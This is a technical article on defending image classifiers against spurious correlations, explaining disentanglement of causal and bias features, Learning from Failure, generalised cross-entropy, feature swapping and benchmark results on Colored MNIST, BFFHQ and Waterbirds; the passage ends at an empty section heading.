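# Disentangling causal and spurious features to defend neural networks against spurious correlations

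## What does it mean to separate causal from spurious features?

A spurious correlation is an association between an input feature and the label that holds in a model's training data but not everywhere people use the model. Neural networks easily learn such associations, and their accuracy drops where the associations don't hold. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a network that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network had come to rely on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Each hospital put the token in a slightly different position, and the position helped predict how common the disease was.

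One family of defences tries to divide the network's internal description of each input into a part for causal features, which determine the label in the task as people define it, and a part for bias features, which accompany the label in the training data without determining it. Causal features are called intrinsic or core features in some papers. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, classify these methods as "feature disentanglement" and note that they often give the network two or more branches. "Bias" here does not mean a constant term inside a network or a learning method's built-in preference for some solutions over others, which are two other uses of the word that Parraga, More and colleagues (2022) describe in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*.

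### What a standard network learns from Colored MNIST

The usual test case starts from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, gave each of the ten digits its own colour and painted the strokes of nearly every image in its digit's colour. Their 1% version has 54,509 training images that show a digit in its usual colour, called bias-aligned samples, and 491 that show a digit in some other colour, called bias-conflicting samples. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines a sample as bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the bias feature, here colour, classifies it correctly, and as bias-conflicting if that rule gets it wrong.

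A network for this task has two parts. An encoder turns the image into a vector of numbers, called a representation, and a classifier turns that vector into a probability for each of the ten digits. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct digit. The loss is near zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0.

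A network can remove most of this loss by using colour alone. Guessing evenly among ten digits gives an average cross-entropy of about 2.30. Suppose instead that the network ignores shape, gives 99% probability to the digit that usually has the colour it sees, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other nine. Its loss is then about 0.01 on each aligned image and about 6.8 on each conflicting one, but conflicting images are so rare that the average is roughly 0.07, a 97% reduction. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 491 conflicting images, which a large network can memorise individually without learning the general shape of each digit.

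Nam and colleagues trained a standard network on a Colored MNIST set with 99% aligned images and tested it on an unbiased set, in which every pairing of digit and colour is equally frequent. The network classified 50.34% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.41% when trained on unbiased data. On the conflicting test images alone, the biased network scored 44.83%. Aligned images make up only a tenth of an unbiased test set with ten digits and ten colours, so these figures imply that it classified almost every aligned image correctly. A network that used only colour would have scored 10% on the full test set, so this one had learned something about shape but often relied on colour when the two conflicted.

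The damage depends on how rare the conflicting samples are. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a standard network reached 82.17% accuracy on the unbiased test set when 5% of the training images were conflicting, 52.09% at 1% and 35.19% at 0.5%. Figures from different papers are only roughly comparable because the datasets differ in detail. For example, *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) lists a Colored MNIST split with 44,500 aligned and 450 conflicting images.

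### Faces and birds

BFFHQ (Biased Flickr-Faces-HQ) applies the same design to photographs. Lee and colleagues selected faces from an existing collection so that most of the women are young (10 to 29) and most of the men are old (40 to 59). Age is the label and gender is the bias feature. The training set has 19,104 aligned images and 96 conflicting ones. Lee and colleagues test only on conflicting faces, because a network that relied on gender would still get the aligned half of an unbiased test set right. A standard network scored 56.87% on the conflicting faces, little better than chance.

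Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water scenes and 95% of the landbirds on land scenes, and the rest on the opposite background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, called worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%.

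Both datasets have variants. *AIM* (2025) uses a version of Waterbirds in which no training image conflicts with the correlation. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of image generators, uses BFFHQ and Biased MNIST, which colours the background of each digit rather than its strokes. Where the colour is placed affects how the features can be separated. One can crop a bird out of its scene, at least in principle, but the colour and shape of a painted stroke occupy the same pixels, and so do the signs of age and gender in a face. Cropping cannot separate such features, so they have to be separated in the representation.

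### The causal diagram and its two paths

In *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) present the problem as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to produce the second. They drew it for networks that classify graphs, but it fits images equally well. Two hidden factors, the causal factor C (the digit's shape) and the bias factor B (its colour), produce the input X (C → X ← B). The label Y depends on C alone (C → Y). The network turns X into a representation Z and Z into a prediction. The diagram uses Y for both the label and the prediction because training pushes them to agree. B and C are also correlated (B ↔ C), but the diagram doesn't specify whether one causes the other or something else causes both.

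The rule for reading such a diagram is that two variables are statistically dependent if at least one open path connects them. A path that runs through a chain of arrows is open. A path is closed where two arrows meet head to head, as they do at X on the way from B to C, so long as nobody holds the variable at the meeting point fixed. In this diagram two open paths connect the bias factor to the prediction:

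- **Through the input:** B → X → Z → Y. Colour enters the image, the encoder records it, and the classifier uses it. Repaint a red zero in the colour of the sevens and the prediction may change, though the digit has not.
- **Through the causal factor:** B ↔ C → Y. Here colour has no influence on the prediction at all. Most zeros are red, so even a network that cannot see colour will answer "zero" mostly for red images.

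Disentanglement addresses the path through the input. The network splits its representation into a vector z_c for causal information and a vector z_b for bias information, usually with two encoders that learn from different samples, and bases its prediction on z_c. The path through the causal factor remains, because the link C → Y is the task itself and must stay. Decorrelation therefore breaks the only other link in that path, the one between B and C. Fan and colleagues do this by joining vectors from different inputs to make training examples in which the usual pairing of causal and bias information no longer holds.

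The second step is necessary because a classifier can still learn to rely on colour after the features have been separated. If z_c contained only shape, a classifier that used only z_c would be safe. Its answers would correlate with colour on biased data, but the correlation would vanish on an unbiased test set. In the design of Lee and colleagues, however, the classifier that makes the final prediction receives z_c and z_b joined together. Even if the split is perfect, on the 1% version of Colored MNIST the z_b from an image holds the colour that goes with the digit in z_c about 99% of the time, so the classifier can go on predicting the digit from the colour. If the split is imperfect and some colour has leaked into z_c, training on the biased data does little to discourage the leak. Once colour and digit no longer go together in the training examples, relying on colour lowers accuracy,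 and training can remove that reliance.

A more direct remedy, adding a penalty that forces z_c and z_b to be statistically independent on the biased data, fails for a reason explained in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021). When two quantities are correlated, vectors that encode them accurately must also be correlated, so z_c and z_b can become independent only if at least one of them stops being accurate. The paper works through a small case in which a linear model recovers two quantities, with a correlation of 0.8, from noisy measurements and is then tested on data where the correlation is zero.

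| Training objective | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction error, parts forced to be independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction error, parts independent given the true value | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With prediction error as the only objective, the model used each measurement to correct the noise in the other, and lost accuracy when the correlation disappeared. Requiring full independence gave worse results on both kinds of data. The objective in the last row requires only that the two parts share no information beyond what the correlation between the true quantities explains. Formally, I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0, where I is mutual information (the amount that one variable reveals about another) and s₁ and s₂ are the true quantities. For Colored MNIST this would mean, among other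 things, that within the images of sevens the digit vector reveals nothing about colour. With this objective, the model lost one percentage point on the correlated data and kept its accuracy when the correlation disappeared. The example is linear and training uses the true values of both quantities, which is more information than most debiasing methods have, but the objection to plain independence does not depend on either condition.

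### In what sense the features are causal

In this literature, the arrow C → Y nearly always represents a decision about the task rather than a finding about the world. Age is the causal feature in BFFHQ because Lee and colleagues chose it as the label, not because an experiment showed that age, rather than gender, causes the label. Had they chosen gender, they could have used the same photographs, with gender as the causal feature and age as the spurious one. The 19,104 aligned images would still have formed the same two groups, young women and old men, and the two tasks would have differed only in how they grouped the 96 conflicting faces.

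Nam and colleagues tested this reversal on Colored MNIST, with colour as the target and digit as the bias feature. A standard network trained on biased data reached 99.97% accuracy on the unbiased test set, compared with 100% after training on unbiased data. The correlation was as strong as before, but it barely lowered accuracy because colour was easier for the network to learn than shape. Whether a feature counts as causal therefore doesn't determine whether a network will rely on it.

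The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it connects the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background in Waterbirds would be the relevant feature and the bird's own traits would be spurious. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. For example, waterbirds do spend more time on water, but a photographer's signature might appear only on pictures of waterbirds because of how the images were collected.

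In statistics, by contrast, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but arose by chance or from a third variable that influences both of the others. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. The rest, where they gave a reason, called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), is socially or ethically harmful (80) or is not something a person would use (53); a paper could give several reasons. These criteria can conflict. Background is a fairly reliable guide to birds in ordinary photographs, so a model that ignores it may lose some accuracy on those photographs but do better on a gull in a forest. Which is preferable depends on where people will use the model, so the choice cannot be made from the training images alone.

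### An older meaning of disentanglement

The term "disentanglement" had a more ambitious meaning in earlier work, which sought a representation with a separate coordinate for every factor of variation in the data, often without using labels. One number would encode an object's size, another its colour and another the angle of view. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, point out that such methods generally assume the factors vary independently, which real factors rarely do. Their example is foot length and body height. People can imagine either one changing alone, but in a collection of photographs taller people tend to have longer feet, so a model may encode both as a single "size".

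"On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data" studied 4,260 models, many of them trained on data with deliberately added correlations, and found that the correlations reappeared in the representations. In one set of 180 models trained on images where an object's size strongly correlated with the viewing angle, even the model with the best disentanglement score mixed size and angle across two coordinates. The paper also proved that when the true factors correlate, a generative model that assumes independent coordinates can match the data perfectly only with an entangled representation, so the entanglement is not an accident of training.

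The split into z_c and z_b requires much less. Colour must stay out of z_c, but the thickness, slant and curvature of a digit can be mixed together anywhere within it. The method can also use the label as a guide, along with the few conflicting samples, which show that a digit can appear without its usual colour. Even so, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation remains difficult, because conflicting samples are so scarce and because attributes such as age and gender are complex and highly correlated in real photographs.

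## How can a network find the spurious part without being told what it is?

Keeping colour out of z_c requires knowing, at least roughly, which images break the usual pairing of digit and colour. People could label the colour of every image, but this is slow and works only for a bias that somebody has already noticed. Nam and colleagues instead assumed that a network learns harmful biases early in training, and that the images it still gets wrong at that point are mostly bias-conflicting. Without such labels, some assumption is needed because biased data alone do not show which of two predictive features people intended the network to use.

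Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. One learns to rely on the bias, and the other concentrates on the images the first gets wrong. Lee and colleagues turned the pair into two branches of one model, each with its own encoder and classifier. Fan and colleagues use the same loss on graphs.

### Networks learn the easier feature first

The assumption came from the experiment that swapped digit and colour as target and bias, in which the correlation did almost no harm when colour was the target. Nam and colleagues found the same asymmetry on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each of ten kinds of object usually has its own type of image damage, such as frost or fog. When 99% of the training images had the usual damage for their object, a network trained to name the object scored 22.72% on unbiased test images, compared with 80.00% after training on unbiased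 data. A network trained to name the damage scored 98.34%, compared with 99.62%.

The order of learning also differed between harmful and harmless biases. When the bias was harmful, the loss on aligned images quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only once the loss on aligned images was low. One would expect this rise, because a network that has just learned to answer "zero" for red gives a red seven a lower probability of being a seven than an untrained network would. When the bias was harmless, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

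For a while, the loss on an image indicates whether the image conflicts with the bias, even if nobody has specified that the bias is colour. This stops once the network also fits the conflicting images, by learning their shapes or by memorising them. Nam and colleagues compare this with earlier findings that networks trained on data with wrong labels fit common patterns before they memorise the exceptions.

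### The two-branch training, step by step

In the version by Lee and colleagues, each training step runs as follows:

1. Both encoders read the same batch of images and produce a causal vector z_c and a bias vector z_b for each image.
2. The model joins the vectors into z = [z_c; z_b], and both classifiers predict the label from z.
3. The bias branch computes a loss that favours images it already classifies correctly.
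4. The model compares the two branches' ordinary losses and gives each image a weight, which is high if the bias branch does badly on it.
5. The causal branch multiplies its loss on each image by that weight.
6. Each branch's loss updates only that branch's encoder and classifier.

Both classifiers predict the digit, and neither receives colour labels. The branches differ only in which images are weighted most heavily during training.

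The loss in the third step is generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu introduced in 2018 for data with wrong labels. If *p* is the probability that the bias branch gives to the correct label, then

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. To see what a larger q does, differentiate with respect to any weight θ in the branch:

∂GCE/∂θ = −p^(q−1) · ∂p/∂θ = p^q · (−1/p · ∂p/∂θ) = p^q · ∂CE/∂θ.

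The last step holds because the derivative of −log p is −1/p times the derivative of p. Each image's ordinary gradient is therefore multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, the value Nam and colleagues took from the original paper, an image predicted at p = 0.9 keeps about 0.93 of its gradient and one at p = 0.1 keeps about 0.20. Early in training, colour already gives the aligned images a high p, so the branch keeps learning from them and learns much less from the rest. The branch then relies more on colour, which further lowers p on the conflicting images.

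However, generalised cross-entropy does not completely remove the influence of conflicting images. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the network's score for the correct label has size 1 − p. Generalised cross-entropy multiplies this by p^q, which gives about 0.09 for an aligned image with p = 0.9 and 0.18 for a conflicting image with p = 0.1. The conflicting image therefore still has about twice the effect of the aligned one, compared with nine times under ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient drops to 0.04 only when p falls to about 0.01.

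This reduction has a large effect on accuracy. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy, the final model scored 49.90% on unbiased Colored MNIST, about the same as a standard network, compared with 74.01% when they used generalised cross-entropy. The biased network trained with ordinary cross-entropy had partly learned the digits and got about half of the conflicting images right, so its errors did not reliably show which images conflicted. The one trained with generalised cross-entropy did little better than guessing on the conflicting images.

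The weight in the fourth step is the difficulty weight

W = CE_b / (CE_c + CE_b),

where CE_b and CE_c are the ordinary cross-entropy losses of the bias branch and the causal branch on the same image. Suppose the causal branch has a loss of 0.5 on each of two images. The bias branch has a loss of 0.05 on the first, a red zero, and 3.0 on the second, a red seven. The aligned zero gets W = 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, and the conflicting seven gets W = 3.0/3.5, or about 0.86. The seven counts more than nine times as much in the causal branch's training. Since the losses on individual images fluctuate, Nam and colleagues compute the weight from a running average.

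The full loss for one image with label y is

L = W · CE(C_c(z), y) + λ · GCE(C_b(z), y),

where C_c and C_b are the two classifiers and λ sets the weight of the bias term. Lee and colleagues used λ = 10 for Colored MNIST and λ = 2 for BFFHQ.

Both classifiers take all of z as input, so by default the causal loss would also train the bias encoder and could teach it to encode shapes. To prevent this, the method treats z_b as fixed when computing the causal branch's gradients, and z_c as fixed when computing the bias branch's. The classifiers can still use both halves of z, which the later feature swapping requires.

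### What the loss leaves open

No term in this loss penalises colour information inside z_c. If a model has separated the two features perfectly, extending z_c with numbers that record the colour leaves every prediction and the loss unchanged, as long as both classifiers give those numbers zero weight.

In an appendix titled "How disentanglement is guaranteed", Lee and colleagues name three safeguards: the different losses of the two branches, the blocked gradients, and the swapped features. These affect what training rewards without restricting what z_c may contain. The blocked gradients stop the causal loss from putting shape into z_b, but colour can still enter z_c because the causal encoder receives the whole coloured image and learns from its own loss.

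The weighting reduces the reward for using colour, but nobody sets the size of the reduction directly. With ten digits and ten colours, colour doesn't help predict the digit only if the conflicting images carry 90% of the total weight. In the 1% version of Colored MNIST, the example weights of 0.09 and 0.86 raise the conflicting share from 0.9% to about 8%, so colour remains a good predictor. With the other losses unchanged, the share would reach 90% only if the bias branch's loss on aligned images fell to about 0.0004, which corresponds to a probability of 99.96% for the correct label. If the loss fell further, colour would become informative again, because a red image would be less likely to be a zero than an image of another colour.

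Wrong labels cause a separate problem. If a red zero is labelled as a seven, the bias branch predicts "zero" and has a high loss. That loss gives the image a high weight, so the wrong label strongly affects the causal branch's training. Generalised cross-entropy was a remedy for wrong labels because it gives less weight to examples that don't fit the common pattern, and bias-conflicting images don't fit it either.

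Accuracy nevertheless improves, though unevenly. When Lee and colleagues tested their two branches without swapping, accuracy rose from 52.09% to 74.03% on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, but only from 25.82% to 27.73% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and from 56.87% to 59.4% on BFFHQ. The gain on BFFHQ was about as large as the variation between runs. Better accuracy also shows only that the predictions depend less on the bias, which z_c may still contain.

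Learning from Failure, which uses two separate networks, did better on some natural photographs. Nam and colleagues trained it to recognise hair colour on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits, with gender as the bias feature. Accuracy on conflicting faces rose from 52.52% to 81.24%, close to the 83.40% of a method that used gender labels. For recognising heavy make-up, it rose from 33.75% to 45.48%, compared with 50.24% for the method with labels.

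### How much depends on the bias branch?

The causal branch learns which images matter from the errors of the bias branch, and those errors are less useful if the bias branch learns too much about the task. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, measured this by comparing two versions of Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST and BFFHQ. One trained the biased network as usual, with generalised cross-entropy, and the other trained it on the true bias labels to make it as biased as possible. The biased network trained as usual did better on unbiased test images, which suggests that it had learned some of the real task. It also produced a smaller gap in W between conflicting and aligned images, and the final classifier was less accurate.

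They then used their knowledge of which images conflicted to remove some from the biased network's training set, while the other network still trained on all the images. The biased network used ordinary cross-entropy here. The table gives the final classifier's accuracy on unbiased test images. In Dogs and Cats, the animal is the label and its colour is the bias feature.

| Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs and Cats |
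|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.75% | 75.88% | 63.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21% | 69.12% | 60.78% |

Conflicting images made up only 1% of the data, yet removing four fifths of them from the biased network's training set raised the other network's accuracy by 17 to 26 points. Removing aligned images undid much of this gain, because the biased network needs many of them to learn the bias well. A filter that removes every doubtful image would therefore also do harm.

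Without bias labels, the filter has to find the conflicting images itself. Lee, Park and colleagues propose BiasEnsemble, which first trains five biased networks from different random starting points for 1,000 steps each. It then drops an image from the bias branch's training set if at least three of the five give the image's label a probability below 0.99. Several networks help because a bias such as gender consists of many visual cues. For example, one biased network focused mainly on the lips and another on the hair.

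BiasEnsemble raised the accuracy of the two-branch model with swapping from 66.00% to 73.48% on BFFHQ and from 65.74% to 80.74% on Dogs and Cats, with 1% conflicting images in each. On Colored MNIST the gain was only about two points. These figures use the best test accuracy that each run reached, which inflates the results of every method but applies equally to all the methods compared. The filter worked less well on photographs. It left 1.4% of the conflicting images in the training set on Colored MNIST, 24% on BFFHQ and 51% on BAR, a set of photographs in which six actions mostly appear in six typical places. The accuracy gain on BAR was about three points.

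Memorisation can still be a problem with generalised cross-entropy. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, point out that biased networks tend to memorise the few conflicting images within very few passes through the data, after which their losses no longer separate these images from the rest. They therefore train an image generator on the biased data, use it to make new images of each class, and train the biased network only on those. When 95% or more of a class shares the bias, the generator mostly reproduces the biased appearance. The resulting classifiers outperformed earlier methods on four benchmark datasets. The approach depends on this strong correlation, because with a weaker one the generator would also make more conflicting images.

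### When does the bias feature really come first?

A better bias branch cannot help if the network does not learn the bias feature first. Theory now gives conditions under which it does. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse a two-class problem in which the bias feature has strength β_s, the causal feature has strength β_c, and a fraction α of the training samples is aligned. If

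β_s (2α − 1) > β_c,

then for some time at the start of training, the expected loss is below log 2, the loss of an even guess, on every aligned sample and above it on every conflicting sample. That is the sorting that the difficulty weight needs. At α = 0.99, the bias feature has to be only about 2% stronger than the causal one. At α = 0.75, it has to be more than twice as strong. The proof relies on an approximation that treats the network as nearly linear in its weights, and it does not say how long the initial period lasts in a real network. On Waterbirds, however, Fazla and Hashemi fed a network the backgrounds and the birds separately during training and found that its response to backgrounds settled much faster.

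LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, don't use that approximation, but they study a simpler task. Each input is a string of d bits. The label depends on whether the first two bits differ, so neither bit predicts it alone, while a third bit, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most samples. They prove that a small network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and that this then suppresses learning of the real rule. Given enough data to learn the rule if there were no shortcut, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on samples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on samples where it conflicts, as d grows. This part of the proof requires the share of conflicting samples to shrink towards zero as d grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, some neurons learned the real rule later in training,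 while others kept the shortcut.

In both results, the bias feature is stronger or simpler than the causal one. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varied the features' complexity directly, using strings of bits in which a function of some bits determines the label and a function of other bits usually agrees with it. In one set-up, both functions are products of bits, which are very hard to learn when they involve many bits. The network learned the simpler, spurious product well before the causal one. In the other set-up, both functions are "staircases", which a network can learn in stages starting with the easiest term, and the network learned both features at the same time.

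The difference determined whether early errors were useful. Qiu and colleagues tested Just Train Twice and SPARE, two methods that guess the conflicting samples from a network stopped early. Both methods found the conflicting samples in the first set-up. On the staircases, and on images with harder spurious features, the overlap between the guessed and true conflicting samples stayed below 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, and giving the guessed samples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues did not test Learning from Failure, but they list it among the methods that need the same separation. They also conclude that the spurious features in the usual benchmarks are much simpler than the causal ones, so success there is little evidence that a method can handle a bias about as hard to learn as the task.

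Their analysis also explains why conflicting images can keep a high loss for so long. Once part of a network has learned the spurious feature as well as the data allow, the gradient for learning the causal feature shrinks to 4α(1 − α) times the size it would have without the correlation, where α is again the aligned fraction. This factor is 0.36 at α = 0.9 and about 0.04 at α = 0.99. A strong correlation therefore lengthens the period in which a difficulty weight can work, as long as the network learns the spurious feature first.

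A network's initial weights and training procedure also matter. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues on pairs of images, networks pretrained on a large photograph collection relied little on the spurious image at any stage. This would leave a bias branch with a weaker signal. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent, two standard procedures for updating a network's weights, on staircase data.

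## What does swapping features between samples achieve?

The difficulty weight focuses the causal branch on conflicting images, but it cannot add new ones. The 1% version of Colored MNIST has only about 49 conflicting images per digit, few enough for the network to memorise. Feature swapping joins the causal vector of one image to the bias vector of another, so the causal branch trains on many more combinations of digits and unusual colours. Lee and colleagues proposed it after an experiment comparing variety with repetition.

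### Variety and repetition

In the experiment, Lee and colleagues used known bias labels to control how many conflicting images entered each training batch of 256. They drew these images from either the 1% dataset or the 5% dataset, which has about five times as many of them. They used Colored MNIST and their own version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, which has corruptions such as blur and noise at the highest of five severity levels.

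| Pool of conflicting images | Conflicting share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied (5% dataset) | 50% | 83.77% | 46.99% |
| Varied (5% dataset) | 1% | 77.97% | 36.66% |
| Narrow (1% dataset) | 50% | 67.19% | 33.08% |

On Colored MNIST, drawing two conflicting images per batch from the varied pool of 2,449 gave better results than drawing 128 per batch from the narrow pool of 491. Each image in the narrow pool reappears about every four batches, compared with about every 1,200 for the varied pool. Lee and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a few conflicting images, most of them thick digits, may fail on thin digits in unusual colours.

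Repetition still helped, as raising the conflicting share from 1% to 50% within the varied pool added about 6 points on Colored MNIST and 10 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The 77.97% figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6 points over three runs, but it is 11 points above the narrow pool's result.

Oversampling only shows the same rare images more often, so it cannot supply this variety, and people rarely have a larger pool of them. The aligned images do include thick, thin and slanted digits, but each is in its usual colour. If a model could combine the shape from one of these images with the colour from another, it could make varied conflicting examples.

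### How the swap works

In each batch, the model computes z_c and z_b for every image, shuffles the bias vectors at random, and joins each causal vector to the bias vector it receives:

z_swap = [z_c; z̃_b].

Suppose a red zero receives the bias vector of a blue seven, where red is the usual colour of zeros and blue of sevens. The causal branch has to answer "zero" for the joined vector, and the bias branch has to answer "seven" for the same vector. The loss is

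L_swap = W · CE(C_c(z_swap), y) + λ_b · GCE(C_b(z_swap), ỹ),

where y is the label of the image that supplied the causal vector and ỹ the label of the image that supplied the bias vector. Training minimises L + λ_swap · L_swap, where L is the two-branch loss on the original vectors.

The two labels encourage each classifier to use its own half of the vector. Across the swapped vectors, the colour in z̃_b does not help the causal classifier predict the digit. The shape in z_c does not help the bias classifier predict its label ỹ, but the colour in z̃_b still matches ỹ about 99% of the time.

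The original images give pairs drawn from the joint distribution p(z_c, z_b), while shuffling gives pairs drawn from p(z_c)p(z_b), in which the two parts are independent. Unlike a penalty for dependence, shuffling changes only how the vectors are paired, not the vectors themselves.

The weight W comes from the original image, so a red zero that receives a blue bias vector keeps its low weight even though the joined vector now conflicts with the bias. But aligned images are so numerous that, with the weights from the earlier example, they still supply about nine tenths of the total weight in the causal part of the swap loss. The causal branch therefore learns from their variety.

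### How many conflicting examples does the swap create?

In a batch of 256 Colored MNIST images with equal numbers of each digit and a 1% conflict rate, about 3 images conflict before the swap (256 × 0.01 = 2.56). After the swap, each digit has a one in ten chance of receiving its usual colour, so about 26 of the joined vectors are aligned and about 230 conflict. With K equally common classes, the expected conflicting share after a swap is 1 − 1/K, no matter how rare conflicting samples were before.

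For a task with two classes, only half of the swapped vectors conflict. Lee and colleagues used batches of 64 for BFFHQ, where 0.5% of the training faces conflict, so the swap raises the expected number of conflicting examples per batch from 0.3 to 32. The other 32 still pair youth with the bias vector of a woman, or old age with that of a man. The conflicting examples are also less varied, because a face can receive only one unusual gender, whereas a digit can receive nine unusual colours. Even so, gender and age are as independent among the swapped vectors as colour and digit are.

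Lee and colleagues widened this difference by setting λ_swap to 1 for Colored MNIST and 0.1 for BFFHQ, so swapped faces counted a tenth as much as original ones. If we ignore the difficulty weights and count original and swapped vectors together, conflicting examples make up about 45% of the causal branch's training on Colored MNIST and about 5% on BFFHQ. The bias feature would become uninformative only at 90% on Colored MNIST and 50% on BFFHQ. Using it therefore still helps somewhat on both datasets, because the model also trains on the unswapped vectors.

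### Accuracy on the three benchmarks

Lee and colleagues compared their full method with standard training, Learning from Failure and ReBias, which Bahng and colleagues published in 2020. Using ReBias requires knowing the type of bias in advance. For a colour or texture bias, it trains a second network that processes only small patches of the image, and trains the main network to differ from it. The BFFHQ figures are for conflicting faces only.

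| Dataset | Conflicting share | Standard | Learning from Failure | ReBias | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.19% | 52.50% | 70.47% | 65.22% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 52.09% | 61.89% | 87.40% | 81.73% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.86% | 71.03% | 92.91% | 84.79% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.17% | 80.57% | 96.96% | 89.66% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.08% | 28.57% | 22.27% | 29.95% |
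| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.82% | 33.07% | 25.72% | 36.49% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.06% | 39.91% | 31.66% | 41.78% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.42% | 50.27% | 43.43% | 51.13% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.87% | 62.20% | 59.46% | 63.87% |

Swapping features beat standard training and Learning from Failure in every row of the results table. Its lead over Learning from Failure was 9 to 20 points on Colored MNIST, but only 1 to 3 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and under 2 on BFFHQ. On two other versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, which used the sets of corruptions from Nam and colleagues, the lead was 0.5 to 3.2 points.

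One plausible reason for the smaller gain is that blur and noise destroy some of the information about the object. A seven keeps its full shape in any colour, but the causal vector of a badly blurred deer can contain only the detail that survived the blur. Joining that vector to the bias vector of a frosted image doesn't restore the lost detail.

ReBias performed best at all four ratios on Colored MNIST, where the advance knowledge it relied on was correct and colour was the only bias. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it did little better than standard training, and slightly worse at the two lowest ratios. Its lead on Colored MNIST may also be partly due to the type of network. In a later comparison, Lee, Park and colleagues gave ReBias a convolutional network, which is well suited to images, while the other methods used a simpler one.

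The advantage of swapping is also smaller in that later comparison. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, Learning from Failure scored 76.81% and swapping 79.99%, a gap of 3 points instead of 20. At 2% and 5% the two were level. Learning from Failure scored higher on BFFHQ with 1% conflicting faces (69.24% to 66.00%) and on Dogs and Cats at the same ratio (71.72% to 65.74%). The later figures are each run's best test accuracy, which may explain part of the change. When both methods used BiasEnsemble to train a better bias branch, their scores were within 2 points of each other on all three datasets at 1%.

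### When should swapping start?

Lee and colleagues begin swapping only after 10,000 training steps, because the two vectors are poorly separated before then. They tested this delay by adding the parts of the method one at a time. Conflicting images made up 1% of the first two datasets and 0.5% of BFFHQ in these tests.

| Training | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 52.09% | 25.82% | 56.87% |
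| Two branches, no swapping | 74.03% | 27.73% | 59.40% |
| Two branches, swapping from the start | 72.29% | 32.81% | 61.27% |
| Two branches, delayed swapping | 81.73% | 52.31% | 63.87% |

On Colored MNIST, swapping from the start lowered accuracy from 74.03% to 72.29%, while delayed swapping raised it to 81.73%. Lee and colleagues conclude that early swapping makes performance worse, but the 1.7-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, and early swapping raised accuracy on the other two datasets. The results better support the narrower conclusion that delayed swapping works better than early swapping.

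The last Corrupted CIFAR-10 figure is doubtful because the main comparison gives 36.49% for what should be the same method on the same data, and the method scored only 51.13% even with 5% conflicting images. If 36.49% is correct, the delay added about 4 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 rather than 20.

### What happens when the bias is weak or rare?

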